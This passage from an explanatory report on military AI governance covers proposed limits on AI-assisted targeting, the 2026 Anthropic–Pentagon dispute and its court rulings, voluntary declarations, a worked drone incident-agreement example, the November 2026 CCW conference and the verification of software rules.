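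The ban's wording would need work, because taken literally it could prohibit an alarm that tells soldiers to take cover. It might also miss the more likely danger, that a model writes the orders and a colonel sends them on without reading them. The colonel would formally be in command, so the army could claim to have obeyed the ban. A better definition would depend on whether a named officer had the time, information and authority to reject each order, and whether that officer had ever rejected one.

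The ban also protects the people best able to object, because a soldier, unlike a drone, can question an absurd order to fire across a border.

The ban would not restrain human commanders, so political leaders also need limits that apply whatever method a commander uses. Suppose a cabinet authorises up to 40 strikes a day on air defences within 50 kilometres of the border. A new tool then finds 400 lawful targets a day, some of them 200 kilometres away. The commander would have to ask the cabinet before exceeding either limit, whether software or extra analysts had found the targets. Rules of engagement already limit where and what commanders may strike, so a cabinet could add a limit on the number of strikes without new law. Waiting for approval would delay some strikes, and leaders would probably have to allow exceptions for self-defence, which commanders could interpret too broadly.

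Neither rule would have prevented the near-confrontation over the Chinese ship in 2026. No AI gave orders, and the military believed it was responding to a nuclear cargo. A rule for that case would require forces to get confirmation from a second source, independent of the AI, before they board or attack a third country's vessel.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also limit how armed forces use their models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on a later court opinion, Hegseth told Anthropic's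 chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February to accept such a term within three days, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. The Pentagon was reportedly using Claude at the time in the war with Iran, which had begun days earlier.

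Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. She found "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. But the Pentagon could not use the disagreement to tell other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

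On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate challenge under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk that justifies a blacklist. Lin's ruling on the parallel designation was then still in effect.

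On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

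### Whether a company should set the limits

The courts have been deciding how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. Whether suppliers should limit how their models are used is a separate question, and there are good reasons to let them. A company knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do, and a contract can take effect while legislators are still debating. "Any lawful use" is also a weak standard where the law sets no limits. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so without a supplier's restriction the Pentagon could use a commercial model in one after completing its own reviews.

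Officials reasonably respond that voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and that a commander needs to know that software will work during an operation. If five suppliers each prohibited different uses, a headquarters that combined their models would have to obey all five sets of rules or work out which model had contributed to each decision. A company could also drop its restrictions as easily as it adopted them, for example after a change of owner.

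Suppliers' limits on how their models are used are hard to enforce. Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. A company can refuse a contract, but once it has signed one, it can't tell whether the customer is obeying it if the hidden use is classified. Competition weakens the limits further, because the Pentagon also has contracts with Anthropic's rivals, and one company may accept a use that another refuses.

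Anthropic's two prohibitions also barely address escalation. Officers who approve thousands of targets proposed by a model are not necessarily engaging in "lethal autonomous warfare". Using a model to identify a ship's cargo would break neither rule, even if the answer nearly caused a clash with China.

Restrictions on military use of a model can be technical, or they can be moral and political. A supplier is well placed to set technical limits, such as ruling out advice in a nuclear crisis because the model has not passed tests for it, much as an engine maker sets a maximum temperature. Refusing to take part in autonomous killing, even if the model does it well, is a moral and political limit. A company should be free to decline such work, as any supplier can, but the public shouldn't depend on it to do so. Congress or a treaty would have to set that limit for everyone.

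### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Confidence-building measures require less of states than a ban. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November, dropping a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but not Russia or China. Endorsing states commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, and testing throughout a system's life. They also commit to being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is the commitment most relevant to escalation.

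The declaration has no legal force and no body to check compliance. It can still help a defence ministry official seeking money for tests, who can point to the government's promise. It does much less to reassure a rival, who can't see whether the tests took place.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have included more countries, but their texts are also voluntary. China endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states supported the "blueprint for action" at the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

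*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments and campaigners met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June for the first UN meeting on military AI. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement and so raise the risk of unintended escalation. The meeting was an informal exchange, so it could not settle what states should do about this risk.

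### An agreement on incidents, worked through

A narrower measure, like the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, might achieve more. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement after years of collisions and mock attacks between their navies. It set rules for how ships should behave near one another and gave the two navies a way to discuss incidents, but did not limit the number of ships. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

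Suppose two rival states, A and B, both fly armed patrol drones over a disputed strait. They agree that every drone will broadcast a signal that marks it as uncrewed, that drones will stay 500 metres apart, and that no drone will open fire merely because it has lost contact with another. Each state also keeps a duty officer available at all hours. One afternoon, two of the drones collide:

1. At 14:03 both drones fall into the sea. Each headquarters sees only that its own drone has vanished, which could mean an attack.
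2. Within a minute the other drones nearby move ten kilometres away from the site. Both states programmed them to do this after any unexplained loss.
3. By 14:15 the duty officers have exchanged a standard message with the time, the position, whether the drone was armed and whether anyone had ordered it to approach.
4. Within 24 hours each state hands over its drone's flight path for the last five minutes. Neither hands over any software.
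5. Within 30 days engineers from both states compare the paths. Each drone detected the other and climbed to avoid it, so they met at a higher altitude.

Each drone's avoidance rule would have worked against an aircraft that held its course. If each state's drones coordinated over a private radio link, for example, neither state could have found the fault by testing its own drones against each other. The engineers agree that in future one drone will climb and the other will descend. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems already coordinate this by radio.

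In this example, the flight paths were enough to show what the drones did and to prevent a repeat, without anyone having to explain a neural network. An incident agreement can therefore work even between states that use opaque systems and keep them secret.

The agreement would not stop a state that wants a conflict. State A could ram state B's drone on purpose and blame the software. B could compare the flight path of A's drone with B's own radar records, and A would struggle to pass off the collision as an accident if its drone had turned towards the target three times. The agreement could also make each state pay for any damage its drones cause, even through a malfunction. A might also stage a collision to clear B's drones from the area, which is a reason to end the automatic withdrawal after an hour or so.

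Such talks are possible even between hostile governments. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing the drone's operators to bring it down in the water. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. But people were flying the Reaper remotely and could decide not to respond. An agreement on autonomous systems would try to preserve that chance to hold back when software controls the aircraft.

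Communication does not always resolve factual disputes. The United States did not believe China's denials about the Yinhe until inspectors had searched the ship. If it had called Beijing in 2026, it might have disbelieved the answer too, but the call would have given American analysts more time to check their report.

### The CCW conference of November 2026

The CCW is the only forum on autonomous weapons in which all the main military powers take part, and its consensus rule gives each of them a veto. At the review conference in November 2026, most states supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of what happened to the text in the final days, though its publisher, Lex International, favours a treaty.

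By Thursday evening delegates had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the text referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning it still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 both were gone. States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that a group of government experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

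| Participant | Position at the conference |
|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions |
| Russia | Existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons; any rules must also respect states' defence interests |
| Pro-treaty states, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | The law of war was not written for automated targeting; wants a binding protocol |
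| International Committee of the Red Cross (no vote) | Wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control; regretted the lack of a clear mandate |

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The experts now have a task and a deadline, but any one state can still prevent a binding result in 2028.

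Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could go to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. The Assembly adopted its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. States negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons through the Assembly, and the nuclear-armed states have stayed out of it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and Russia would probably have the same weakness. It could still bind dozens of other armies and the companies that supply them, which a blocked CCW protocol could not do.

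### Which failures a treaty could reach

A CCW instrument would cover weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Of the three failures, opacity is probably the easiest for a treaty to address. Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Test results could meet part of this standard, as they could in a weapons review. The requirement that people can explain the effects would be harder to meet, and negotiators would have to decide whether a measured error rate is enough.

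A treaty could address behavioural drift by requiring revalidation, although each state would probably still run the tests itself.

A CCW treaty could do much less about escalatory misuse. Governments are worried about the danger, and according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the 2025 resolution names miscalculation and "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" among its concerns. But the CCW belongs to the law of war, which regulates how armies fight, not whether a government should widen a war. A treaty could limit where an autonomous border patrol operates, how long it runs and what it may shoot at, which would reduce the risk of the patrol answering warning shots with an attack. It would not cover a model that advises a cabinet, a tool that helps officers approve more targets or an analyst's false report, because in each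 case a person decides to use force.

### Verifying rules about software

Arms control has usually dealt with things inspectors can count. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit a missile base and check how many warheads a missile carried. But a software update can turn a drone that waits for an operator's approval into an autonomous weapon that attacks by itself, and the update takes minutes and leaves no mark on the outside.

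Inspectors could try to detect such a change with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the code. The inspectors would record the code for the approved software and later compare it with the code from a drone in service. A match would show that the files are the same, but not that the software behaves as the state claims. The drone might also hold the approved file in storage while running another. To rule this out, inspectors would need deep access to the hardware, and few armies would grant it to people who might also look for weaknesses.

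Sampling has its own limits. Suppose a state has 10,000 drones and secretly installs forbidden software on 100. Inspectors who examine 50 at random have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

If inspectors must announce a visit a day ahead, a state with 100 drones can reinstall the approved software on all of them, and the inspectors will have no chance of finding unapproved software. A limit on chips would be easier to inspect, but the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia reportedly used a commercial chip.

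Records offer a partial solution. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states could use cryptographic codes to prove that a person had authorised an attack. In one version, an army would publish a hash of each day's log of approvals but keep the log secret. If investigators later questioned a strike, the army would give them that day's log, and they would compute its hash and compare it with the published one. A match would show that nobody had edited the log since the day of the attack, but not that the entries were true to begin with or that the officer had used any judgement in approving the strike.

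The nuclear pledges are harder still to verify, because no state will let a rival examine the software that informs its leaders. A government may keep such a pledge anyway, since a false warning endangers the country that receives it as well as its enemy. Rivals can verify conduct much more easily than software. If two states agree to keep their drones 500 metres apart, either can measure the distance by radar.
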